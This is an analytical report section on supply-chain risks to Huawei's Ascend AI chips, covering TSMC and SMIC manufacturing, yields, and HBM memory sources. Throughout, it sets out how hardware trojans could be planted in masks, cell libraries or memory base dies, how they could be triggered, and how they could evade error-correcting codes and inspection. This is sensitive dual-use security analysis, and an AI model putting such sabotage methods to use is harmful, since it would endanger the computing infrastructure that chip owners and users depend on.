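TSMC clearly had access, one of the four things an attacker needs, because it printed every layer of the dies. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million working dies took at least 36,000 wafers. An early change to the masks could have reached nearly all of the dies. Nobody at TSMC could alter them after the company stopped shipping in October 2024.

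TSMC also had the complete layout, which it needed to print the chip. Perez and Pagliarini needed no other design files for their trojan. An Ascend die is vastly larger than their test chip, but an insider at TSMC had months to study it. Some of TSMC's engineers may also have recognised features from the accelerator that Huawei had planned to make there in 2020. The layout doesn't show the customer's real name, but an attacker doesn't need it to damage the arithmetic units.

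The dies' destination was partly hidden. TSMC's paperwork led to Sophgo, and there is no public sign that it named Huawei. But Sophgo was openly Chinese, and Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI applications, which alone should have stopped TSMC from making it for a company headquartered in China. If he is right, an engineer who looked closely could have worked out that the dies were going into Chinese AI hardware. Someone who wanted to target one laboratory, or Huawei's own data centres, would have needed to know much more.

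Triggering the trojan would have been the hardest part of any attack that required communication. An outsider can send text to any Ascend cluster that serves the public, but each model's software converts text into numbers differently before it reaches the chip. Someone altering the masks in 2023 would have had to choose a trigger that worked with models nobody had built yet. Sabotage based on a counter or on premature ageing avoids this problem.

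Huawei also had to trust Sophgo. The chip layout presumably passed through Sophgo on its way to TSMC, so Sophgo's staff would have had a chance to alter the file. Huawei had less reason to fear a Chinese company than a Taiwanese one, but a foreign agent at Sophgo would have had a better chance than anyone at TSMC of learning who the real customer was.

### Whether secrecy protected Huawei

Buying secretly through Sophgo could have protected Huawei from tampering, just as someone who buys a laptop from a randomly chosen shop is harder to target than someone who orders one by name. If TSMC's managers did not know that the chips were for Huawei, they had no reason to tamper with them to target Huawei. If they found out, the lawful response was to stop production, which they did in 2024.

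Even if the secret held, this protection was limited, because it hid Huawei's name but not that a Chinese company was buying AI chips. An intelligence service interested in Chinese AI in general would have had enough reason to target Sophgo's order, and could have worked through one TSMC employee without telling management.

Secrecy would have made Huawei more vulnerable to tampering if a government had discovered the scheme. That government could have let the purchases continue and altered the dies, as states have done with other covert purchases. An ordinary customer can send engineers to the foundry, ask about odd test results and complain about a bad batch. Huawei could do these things only through Sophgo, and every awkward question risked exposing the arrangement. Huawei could compare finished dies with its original layout, but that is slow and difficult.

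How plausible this is depends on who knew about the scheme before October 2024. Huawei must have known. If Sophgo's denial is true, it didn't know where its own chips were going, which is hard to believe for an order of this size. TSMC says it told the authorities in October 2024 that one type of customer chip "might have been diverted". In its annual report, it also argues that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final user (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). Heim's criticism and this defence can both be right, because TSMC could have recognised a forbidden type of chip without knowing that it was for Huawei.

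The earliest sign that Washington knew is The Information's mid-October 2024 story about the investigation. TSMC had not yet said publicly that it had notified anyone, so it is unclear whether the investigators or the company acted first. By early 2025 officials were giving CSIS estimates of the number of dies, and an unnamed Taiwanese official had acknowledged to the New York Times that Huawei had ended up with the chips. None of these sources indicates that either government knew while TSMC was still making the dies.

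That is limited reassurance, since a successful secret operation would not appear in such sources. A better reason for doubt is how much the order helped Huawei. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. A government that knowingly allowed the order would have given its main rival enough silicon for more than a million AI chips, in return for a hidden change that might never work and that Huawei might find. The Commerce Department was trying to prevent that transfer. An intelligence agency could have weighed the matter differently, or kept its knowledge from the Commerce Department, so the possibility remains.

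Even if TSMC altered nothing, it could still be a source of risk. It has been giving American authorities information and documents about the case. If these include the chip's layout, or if someone steals a copy that TSMC kept, specialists could search the layout for Huawei's own design mistakes, which an attacker could then exploit.

### Server processors and network switches

TSMC may have unknowingly made other Huawei parts besides the Ascend dies. An AI server also needs a general-purpose processor to run the operating system and give the accelerators their work, and Huawei's own line is called Kunpeng. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei had managed to get Kunpeng processors made on TSMC's 5 nm process, a generation ahead of the Ascend's 7 nm. They believed the same of the CloudMatrix's switch chips, which they thought Huawei was obtaining through shell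 companies and stockpiling.

The published case is weaker than the one for the Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues show a picture of the Kunpeng 930, but argue mainly that Huawei had used shell companies before and had a motive to do so again, since each chip TSMC made would free capacity at SMIC for Ascends. They refer to "ample evidence" that the practice continued, but name no company behind these orders and describe no teardown like the one that exposed Sophgo. In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie had mentioned a rumour that another intermediary was still buying wafers for Huawei, but said they could not verify it.

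Official statements from 2026 are consistent with the allegation about Kunpeng and the switches but do not confirm it, so it is best treated as an informed suspicion. Moolenaar wrote in August that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over concerns similar to those about Sophgo, but he did not say what those firms had ordered. In the same letter he asked BIS whether it had uncovered any diversion resulting from failures to follow the foundry rule.

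If it is correct, it matters more for theft than one would expect from the number of chips. An accelerator die sits deep inside the server and has few ways to send data out. Weights would be easier to copy from the server processor, which handles storage and usually the connection to the wider network, or from the switches, which carry data between accelerators that can include parts of the model. Replacing TSMC's Ascend dies with SMIC's would not remove the server processors or switches, so a cluster whose accelerators are entirely Chinese could still depend on TSMC.

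## Ascend dies made by SMIC

Huawei has probably used up most of its stockpile of TSMC dies, so new Ascends depend increasingly on SMIC. A foreign government has little chance of getting SMIC's managers to cooperate against Huawei. But SMIC cannot buy the best manufacturing equipment, probably discards many of the large dies it makes, and has more orders than it can fill, all of which affect how easily someone could alter a die unnoticed.

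### Printing fine lines with older machines

The lithography machines, or scanners, in the most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and export restrictions prevent it from selling them to China. SMIC uses older scanners with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is 193 nanometres. In a single exposure, these can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured from one line to the next. A 7 nm-class chip needs some of its lines at half that spacing or less. ("7 nm" is a conventional name for a generation of manufacturing, not a measurement.)

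SMIC makes finer lines by multiplying them after printing. In double patterning, engineers print a row of ridges, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. They then remove the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. These walls have half the spacing of the ridges and serve as a stencil for etching the chip. Quadruple patterning repeats the coating and removal to produce four lines for each original one.

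*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei. The chip's transistors are built on upright silicon fins about 32 nanometres apart, which fits quadruple patterning, where a printed spacing of 128 nanometres is divided by four. The lowest wiring layer, with a spacing of 32.5 nanometres, also seems to need quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning.

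The extra steps require more masks and create more chances to misalign one layer with the next. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, repeated exposures raise the defect rate, and accurate alignment only partly makes up for it. ASML's best DUV scanners align layers to within one nanometre, but the company is not allowed to sell China scanners more accurate than 1.5 nanometres.

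SMIC has had three 7 nm-class processes. It was shipping chips made on the first, N+1, by 2022. Huawei's phones have used chips made on the second, N+2, since late 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third, N+3, in the Kirin 9030. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's standard cells as about 18% smaller than N+2's. They put N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm-class process. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process about twice as dense.

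### Which process makes the Ascend 950

Tom's Hardware reported that SMIC was believed to have made the Ascend 910B's processor die on its N+1 process, though TSMC also made dies for that chip. Epoch AI says the Ascend 950 uses SMIC's N+3 process. It expects Huawei to use N+3 again for the 960, then move to a process about 20% denser for the 970 in 2028.

In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) instead judged N+3 unsuitable for AI chips in data centres, though it accepted that the process could produce a good phone chip. DUV has limits and the process is new, so TechInsights expected too few of the much larger AI dies to work.

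These views can be reconciled. TechInsights was judging whether N+3 made commercial sense, and it allowed that China might persist out of national pride. Huawei cannot order from TSMC, so it has reason to accept yields that Nvidia would reject. It also designed the 950 around dies of only about 400 square millimetres.

A teardown could settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one that identifies the 950's process. Shan and Patel (2026) came closest in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. In October, they timed how quickly each core of a 950PR could read from memory, and the cores fell into two groups, one for each processor die. Timing tests can reveal how a chip is organised but not which process was used to make it. Epoch AI's answer is plausible but unconfirmed. The process matters more for supply than for tampering, since SMIC's staff would handle the layout under either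 one.

### Yield and die size

A simple formula relates yield to the size of the die:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the die's area, and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If defects land at random, a die has A × D of them on average, and the chance that it has none is exp(−A × D). Doubling the area squares the yield, so a 50% yield becomes 25%.

SMIC doesn't publish D, so any calculation has to start from an assumption. If 70% of phone chips work and each has an area of 137 square millimetres, roughly the size of the Kirin 9030, then D is about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, because exp(−1.37 × 0.26) is 0.70. At that rate, 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. The table also shows the results for higher and lower phone-chip yields.

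| Assumed phone-chip yield | Defects per cm² | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 74% | 60% | 54% |
| 70% | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 13% | 3% | 2% |

The last column shows why Huawei would build the 950 from two dies, which have a combined area of 800 square millimetres. If Huawei made a single die of that size, one defect would ruin the whole die, and at 0.26 defects per square centimetre only 12% would work. With two dies, Huawei can test each one and package only those that pass, which takes about a third as much wafer area per working chip.

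The savings compared with the 910C are similar. A wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's dies or about 140 of the 950's. On the 70% assumption, SMIC would get 14 working 910C dies from a wafer, enough for seven 910Cs, or about 50 working dies for the 950, enough for 25 chips. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C, but SMIC would still get more than twice as much computing power per wafer by making 950s. These figures ignore packaging losses.

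Reports of SMIC's actual yields rarely include percentages. Patel and colleagues called them poor in September 2025, but wrote that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. If they meant a million a year, their capacity estimates imply that at least about 20% of the dies worked. This minimum is close to the 18% in the table, but their statement would also fit a much higher yield.

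The formula probably underestimates the share of large dies that are usable. Defects tend to cluster, so they ruin fewer dies than the same number spread evenly. A maker can also switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a lower grade, which Shan and Patel say Huawei does.

### How much SMIC can make

Estimates of Chinese capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. The first estimate is of what the equipment could process and the second is of output, which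 may explain part of the gap.

Even the lower figure could cover production of the Ascend 950. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes 1.07 million of these chips, which would take about 2.7 million working dies if one package in five fails. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would need to process about 4,400 wafers a month. If only 13% of the dies work, as in the bottom row of the table, it would need about 12,000, more than half of the lower figure.

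Other companies want the same production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider the shortage of capacity a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than the quality of Chinese designs. SMIC as a whole, including its older processes, was running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), though a memory shortage could also explain that.

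### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, may now be able to make 7 nm-class chips, like SMIC. Reuters' sources said it could, and that it would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Heise's summary of the Reuters story adds that Huawei reportedly took part and that the AI chip designer Biren plans to use the line. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. But in August James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, so Hua Hong's output was probably small.

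Huawei also seems to be building its own factories, or fabs. Patel and colleagues describe fabs that work only for Huawei and employ Huawei staff, and they believe Huawei owns and runs them. They cite reporting that these fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

They infer that Huawei owns these companies, which TrendForce calls only "Huawei-linked". One, PengXinWei, reportedly runs pilot lines for Huawei's chip development, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, is aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」／28年までに内製化70％の国家戦略* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine FACTA, similarly describes Huawei opening manufacturing sites and using subsidiaries and affiliates to bring its supply chain in-house.

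Hua Hong would give Chinese chip designers a second foundry with its own workforce and buildings, so an SMIC engineer working for a foreign agency couldn't reach the dies made there. It would otherwise add little independence, because its process comes from SMIC and the government arranged the transfer. Companies that license a process usually receive its design rules and standard cells as well, so a doctored cell in SMIC's library could spread to Hua Hong's chips. If both foundries made the same die, Huawei could compare the results, which might expose tampering at one of them but not a change in the layout Huawei had sent to both.

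With its own fabs, Huawei would have to trust fewer companies. Customers such as DeepSeek and ByteDance would gain less, because they already have to trust Huawei as the designer. They would also lose whatever protection comes from having a separate company handle the layout. If a foreign agent got into Huawei's design team, no outside foundry would have a chance to notice anything strange.

### What an attacker would need at SMIC

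A hostile government would find it harder to get access to SMIC than to a foreign foundry. It would have to recruit an employee, break into a network or tamper with equipment before SMIC installed it. One employee may be enough, since the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues describe needs only access to the right files. SMIC is also still making new Ascends, whereas the opportunity to tamper with them at TSMC ended in 2024. Peddie reports that Huawei is releasing new chips every year and has brought forward the training version of the 960 by three quarters. Each new design needs new masks, which gives an attacker another opportunity.

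A network intruder might be able to tamper with an Ascend chip without breaking into SMIC. The layout starts on Huawei's computers, and American intelligence has broken into Huawei's networks before. If someone altered the layout file there, SMIC would receive it as the genuine design and manufacture the chip with the alteration.

Imported machines offer a weaker way to tamper with the chips. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that China still lagged in lithography and in high-end metrology, the equipment that measures each layer. According to heise, Chinese scanners are good enough only for 28 nm-class and older processes. Patel and colleagues report that ASML can still sell some SMIC sites a scanner capable of 7 nm-class work. A scanner copies whatever is on the mask, so a doctored scanner could misalign layers or stop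 working but could hardly add a useful circuit. A machine that writes the masks could add one, and a metrology machine could help hide it. Imported design software is a smaller risk for Huawei, because an American trade blacklist cuts Huawei off from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence. Ahmad and Wagner describe how Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities built their own tools instead. The United States briefly restricted software sales to other Chinese designers in 2025, but they can buy American software for less advanced chips and so still have to trust it.

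An outsider can learn a lot about SMIC's process without recruiting an insider. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which is for sale, reconstructs the sequence of manufacturing steps and the complete set of lithography masks from a phone chip. It would help an attacker design cells that fit the process, though it would not reveal an Ascend's layout.

Ahmad and Wagner also found only one library of standard cells in the Kirin, whereas TSMC's N6 offers a compact library and a faster one. If the Ascend also uses only one library, all its cells have the same height, which would probably give an attacker more pairs of cells to swap.

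It is much easier to tell where the dies will go than it was at TSMC, where Huawei ordered in Sophgo's name. SMIC's staff can know that they are making an Ascend, and most Ascends go into Chinese data centres, so a foreign government could alter every die with little risk of harming computers in its own country. Reaching a particular laboratory is also easier when that laboratory buys a large share of a chip's output, as DeepSeek plans to do with the 950DT.

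Communicating with an altered chip is still difficult, but easier than it would have been in 2023. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released code that adapts several of its basic software tools to Ascend chips. An attacker who studies it can see how a leading model's calculations reach the hardware, and might choose a better trigger. The code came too late for the first 950 dies, which were in production by early 2026, but it could help someone target later designs. Shan and Patel describe small general-purpose processors in the 950PR. These can run ordinary programs, so they would probably suit a complicated payload better than the arithmetic units.

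### Whether shortages weaken inspection

The most thorough inspections destroy the chip, so a company that is short of chips may be reluctant to do them. There is no public report that SMIC or Huawei has cut back on inspections for this reason. The idea is an inference from the shortages and low yields, and only part of it is sound.

Low yield gives the manufacturer more rejected dies to inspect. If 35% of the 950's dies work, each wafer produces about 90 that Huawei can't use at full specification. A die ruined by a speck of dust still contains any change someone made to the masks, so engineers can take it apart to look for tampering without losing a sale. They can also take apart failed packages to look for substituted parts. Rejects are less useful for finding changes that someone makes to selected working chips after testing.

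Customers receive only finished cards, so they have to destroy working ones to inspect the chips. A large customer can afford this. If one card in a hundred carried a hidden change, destroying 300 cards chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one altered card. At 250,000 yuan each, the 300 cards would cost 75 million yuan, or about 0.2% of DeepSeek's planned order. A start-up that had waited months for a few hundred cards could not spare that many. Finding the change inside an altered card would be much harder than paying for the card.

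A more serious concern is that engineers could mistake tampering for poor manufacturing. Shan and Patel found that Huawei sells the 950 in many variants with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights, partly because only a fraction of the dies and stacks meet the full specification. Others have defects, use too much power or run too slowly. Nvidia sorts only its processors by quality, but Huawei also sorts the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. With so much normal variation, an engineer who finds a card that runs slowly or uses too much power has little reason to suspect sabotage. The premature ageing that Heidary and Joardar simulated would be especially easy to blame on an immature manufacturing process.

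This excuse is less plausible for a trojan in the masks, because random defects differ from die to die, while a change in the masks appears in every die. If a thousand cards make the same mistake on the same input, the cause is a design flaw, a software flaw or deliberate tampering. An owner can notice the pattern only by recording errors and comparing them across cards, and a company short of computing power may prefer to restart the failed job.

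SMIC and Huawei also have a commercial reason to investigate failures. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC's best engineers are working to raise yield. This work normally includes opening failed dies to find the cause. The engineers might find an alteration while looking for an ordinary defect, particularly if the alteration caused the failure. A trojan that stays dormant during testing would give them no such reason to open the die.

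## Memory: Korean stockpiles, CXMT and Huawei's own stacks

Most Ascend chips built so far use foreign memory, whichever foundry made their processor dies. Huawei has used Korean stacks that Chinese companies bought before American export controls took effect, foreign stacks smuggled in afterwards, and Chinese memory whose maker it doesn't name. Each source gives different people a chance to tamper with the memory.

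### Inside a stack

HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as an electric charge. The memory maker grinds the DRAM dies thin and stacks them on a *base die*. Copper connections called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies, and tiny solder bumps usually join each layer to the next. The base die relays every command, address and piece of data between the DRAM and the processor.

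HBM is fast because each stack has many data connections, with 1,024 in the kind used in the 910C compared with 64 in an ordinary memory module. According to Epoch AI's figures, the 910C's eight stacks together deliver about 3.2 terabytes a second, so about 400 gigabytes pass through each stack's base die every second.

The base die is the best place in a memory stack for a trojan. Each DRAM die holds only part of the data and is made with a process better suited to storage than logic. The base die also contains the circuits for testing and repairing the stack, so an altered one could falsely report that the stack is working properly.

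A malicious base die could corrupt data, copy it or stop responding. Changing a single bit can do damage. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large would wreck a training run at once and prompt an investigation, so a patient saboteur would change less significant bits, in only a few values, and only after a trigger.

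Stealing data is harder, because a memory stack has no connection to the outside world and can transfer data only when the processor requests it. A base die could keep copies of interesting data in spare memory cells, but the copies would stay in the package until something fetched them.

One way to fetch them is to run a program on the same chip. Suppose a cloud company rents one Ascend to several customers in turn. The processor checks whether a program may read an address before it sends the request, but it normally cannot confirm that the reply came from that address. An attacker could rent the chip, write a secret pattern to the tampered memory, and then receive another customer's data when the program requests an address it is allowed to read.

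The other way is to take control of the processor. Accelerators keep their programs in the same memory as their data, so a base die could replace some of the instructions that the processor reads. The processor does have a route to the network, but the attacker would need to know Huawei's instruction format and recognise the right moment to interfere.

Stealing a whole model would also take many altered stacks. Processors usually spread neighbouring addresses across all their stacks, so each of the 910C's base dies handles about an eighth of the data, in small pieces. The model may also be divided among dozens of chips. An attacker who only wants to corrupt the results doesn't have to reassemble the data.

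### What error correction would catch

Data-centre processors generally protect their memory with an error-correcting code. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. When the processor reads the 72 bits back, it recalculates the checks and gets one of 256 possible results. One result means everything matches. Another 72 each identify a single flipped bit, which the processor corrects. The remaining 183 mean more than one bit is wrong, and the processor reports an error it cannot fix.

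This catches clumsy tampering. If a base die scrambled words at random, the processor would report about 71% of them as errors, wrongly "correct" another 28%, and accept 0.4% as valid.

Error correction does little against an attacker who understands the code. Flipping certain sets of four bits turns one valid word into another, and the processor accepts the result. The check bits are usually in the same stack as the data, so both pass through the base die, and a circuit there that recorded enough of them could help an attacker work out how the check bits are calculated. A base die could also return an old but valid word, which the processor would accept unless the code covered the address and the time of writing. Some stacks also correct errors inside the DRAM dies, but that happens before the data reach the base die, so it would not catch changes made there.

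A cryptographic defence would work much better. If the processor encrypted data before storing them and attached a code that depended on a secret key, the base die could neither read the data nor change them unnoticed, though it could still stop responding. But encryption takes power and chip area, and the codes use up some of the bandwidth that HBM exists to provide.

### Thirteen million stacks

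Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the total would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 1.3 million working chips if one package in five fails.

Samsung sold so much to China partly because it had failed to win orders for leading Western accelerators. Its Chinese customers then passed the memory to Huawei. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates. They blame the US government for signalling the restrictions months in advance.

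Sources differ on which memory this was. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, which is two generations behind HBM3E. Epoch AI says the stockpile was largely HBM2E. Buyers would have had little reason to rush to buy memory that remained legal, so the controls probably covered HBM2E too.

Making HBM takes months, so someone who learned of the controls on 2 December could not have altered the circuits in stacks that left Korea that month. But an insider who expected the rush would have had more time. HBM2E was old by then and Samsung had few big Western customers for HBM, so its staff could have guessed that much of what they were making would go to China.

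It is also unclear how many of these stacks Huawei has yet to package. Epoch AI estimates that enough remain for 280,000 more working 910Cs, but it subtracts only the memory used in late 2024 and 2025. The shipment figures from Patel and colleagues cover all of 2024 and imply that Huawei used about 9.8 million stacks in 2024 and 2025, including those lost in packaging. If Huawei received 80% of the 13 million, only about 600,000 were left, enough for fewer than 60,000 working chips. The two estimates would be closer if chips from early 2024 used memory bought before the stockpile. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025.

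Whether the stacks are still loose affects exposure, because loose stacks are easier both to examine and to swap. Huawei can take one apart without losing a processor, but a thief or saboteur in the warehouse can also replace one. Once a stack is packaged with a processor, swapping it means reworking an expensive chip.

### Memory removed from other chips

Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, the Samsung distributors whose revenue Epoch AI used to estimate smuggling, kept supplying Samsung HBM to China after the controls took effect. The memory was allegedly shipped in a package with a cheap chip that did not work as a processor. Buyers could then remove the memory and mount it beside an AI processor. The chip presumably made the package look like a product that the controls did not cover.

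Much of the public evidence is jumps in that revenue. Patel and colleagues say they exposed the scheme privately in January 2025 and publicly later. By September the revenue had returned to normal, which they took as a sign that the shipments had stopped. The rise and fall fit their account, but revenue alone doesn't show what a company sold or where the products went. Epoch AI still calls the smuggling an allegation.

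To recover memory this way, a technician has to heat the package until the solder melts, lift off a stack of very thin dies, clean its contacts and solder it to a new base. Any of these steps can crack a die or weaken a connection, and the damage may appear only after months of use. Sabotage that caused similar failures could be mistaken for this accidental damage.

Smuggling continued after the alleged scheme. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese chipmakers had increasingly turned to unofficial channels. HBM can cost several times more through those channels.

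Those prices suggest that Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory in 2026 may be too high, because it assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. If sellers charged three times as much, the same revenue would correspond to a third of the memory, enough for about 27,000 chips. But Epoch AI tracks only two companies, and Patel and colleagues thought there could be other sources.

### CXMT's slow start in HBM

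ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, puts its share of global DRAM revenue at 9% in the third quarter of 2026. HBM is much harder to make, and 2026 reports seem to conflict on whether CXMT is producing any.

Most of the disagreement between reports on CXMT's HBM disappears when they are read in date order. By the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, a trial on the real production line before the process is proven, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production. On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers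 and expected to start limited production within two months. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. CXMT has therefore made samples and trial batches, and is only now starting to sell in limited numbers.

Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. Losses compound as layers are stacked, so a much smaller difference at each step could produce this gap. If every loss came from adding eight layers one at a time, CXMT would succeed at 82% to 86% of the steps and SK Hynix at about 96%. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to raise the yield.

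Epoch AI bases its forecast of CXMT's HBM output on SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would be starting 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, about 9% of its DRAM wafers. The estimate rises to 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, so wafers started after July 2026 don't end up in Ascends until 2027. If the increase was steady, CXMT was starting about 20,000 HBM wafers a month in July.

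From these figures, Epoch AI estimates 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Each would need four 24-gigabyte stacks, so Huawei would need about 1.2 million good stacks, allowing for one failed package in five. That number is hard to reconcile with a supplier that was still sending out samples in October. CXMT may have been quietly supplying Huawei with plain HBM3, or Huawei may have another source, but it is more likely that many of these chips will arrive in 2027.

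A delay would leave Huawei more exposed to foreign memory in the short run. If none of the 240,000 chips were finished in 2026 and everything else went to plan, chips with foreign HBM would provide about half the computing power in Huawei's output for the year, up from 43%.

Other Chinese companies may add to the supply. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. It expects SwaySure, another memory maker, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030 but counts none from it now. Both figures are modelling assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how much memory either company has delivered.

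### Huawei's own designs

In September 2025 Huawei announced two kinds of memory of its own design for the Ascend 950, both described in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). HiBL 1.0, for the 950PR, is the cheaper one. HiZQ 2.0, for the 950DT, delivers 4 terabytes a second. Huawei calls both HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that HiBL qualifies.

A company can design a memory stack and put its own name on it while one firm makes the DRAM, another makes the base die and a third assembles them. Huawei has not named the maker of either product. It may be protecting a supplier, because the US government has punished other companies that helped Huawei. In September 2025 CXMT was still not on the American trade blacklist, and Patel and colleagues were arguing that it should be.

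CXMT is the obvious candidate to have made both HiBL and HiZQ. Epoch AI thinks HiBL may be a custom CXMT product that follows no industry standard. CXMT's memory may be too slow for HiZQ, though. According to one of Reuters' sources, its HBM3E performed in tests more like SK Hynix's HBM3. At the standard HBM3 speed, a stack delivers 819 gigabytes a second, so four would deliver about 3.3 terabytes a second, less than the 4 that Huawei advertises. Perhaps CXMT's stacks run a little faster than the standard, or HiZQ has more data connections. Some 950DTs may also contain foreign HBM3E, as Epoch AI's estimate assumes.

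Another design came to light in late November 2026, when the International Solid-State Circuits Conference published its draft programme for 2027. Huawei's paper describes a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the new HBM4 standard. The stack has five layers and includes its own memory controllers, the circuits that schedule reads and writes. 李 (2026), in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*, points out that the conference accepts only designs already built and measured in silicon. Huawei therefore has a working sample, but this doesn't mean that anyone can mass-produce it. 王 found it unclear whether the design is connected to the memory planned for the Ascend line. Huawei is due to present the results on 16 February 2027.

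Hybrid bonding joins the layers by fusing copper pads on one wafer to those on the next, without solder. Huawei's version bonds whole wafers before they are cut into dies. This allows very dense connections but prevents the maker from choosing only good dies for each stack. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers work, 59% of the stacks will have five good layers.

The design has one clear security advantage over ordinary HBM. It has no solder to melt, so a smuggler or saboteur could not separate the layers to replace one without destroying the stack.

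The memory controllers are more worrying. They normally sit on the processor die, where they can check what comes back from the memory. If Huawei moves the error checking into the stack along with the controllers, whoever makes the layer that holds them will control both the data and the check. Huawei has not said how it divides these functions between the processor and the stack, and the processor could still do its own check. Nvidia is also developing base dies that take over some memory control, so this concern isn't limited to China.

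The paper doesn't identify the manufacturer either. CXMT will present DRAM made with hybrid bonding at the same conference, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, already sells products built this way. Neither company has a confirmed role in Huawei's stack, though both have relevant experience.

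### Which memory deserves the most suspicion

Samsung could have altered the stockpiled stacks more thoroughly than anyone who handled them later, and South Korea is an American ally. But the stacks were a standard product, so changing the ordinary masks would have put the trojan into every customer's memory. Making a separate version for China would have involved many more people, and Huawei could look for one by comparing its base dies with those in the same model of stack sold elsewhere.

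An attacker at Samsung would also have known little about the processor that would use the memory. Samsung sold the stacks to Chinese customers first, and the orders did not include Huawei's error-correcting code or instruction format. Crude sabotage, such as a counter that stops the stack after two years, is therefore more practical than stealing data or carefully corrupting it. The attacker could not adjust the attack later, because memory stacks don't normally receive updates from their maker.

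Reworked memory has passed through distributors, packagers, smugglers and repair workshops, and the final buyer may not know who handled it. Few of these people could do much to the circuits. A workshop can heat, clean and relabel a stack, or sell a worn one as new. To deliver a malicious base die, someone would have to substitute a specially made stack, which would probably require help from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the three companies that supply almost all HBM. Micron is American, so if the grey-market stock included its products, some chips would contain memory from a supplier under US jurisdiction.

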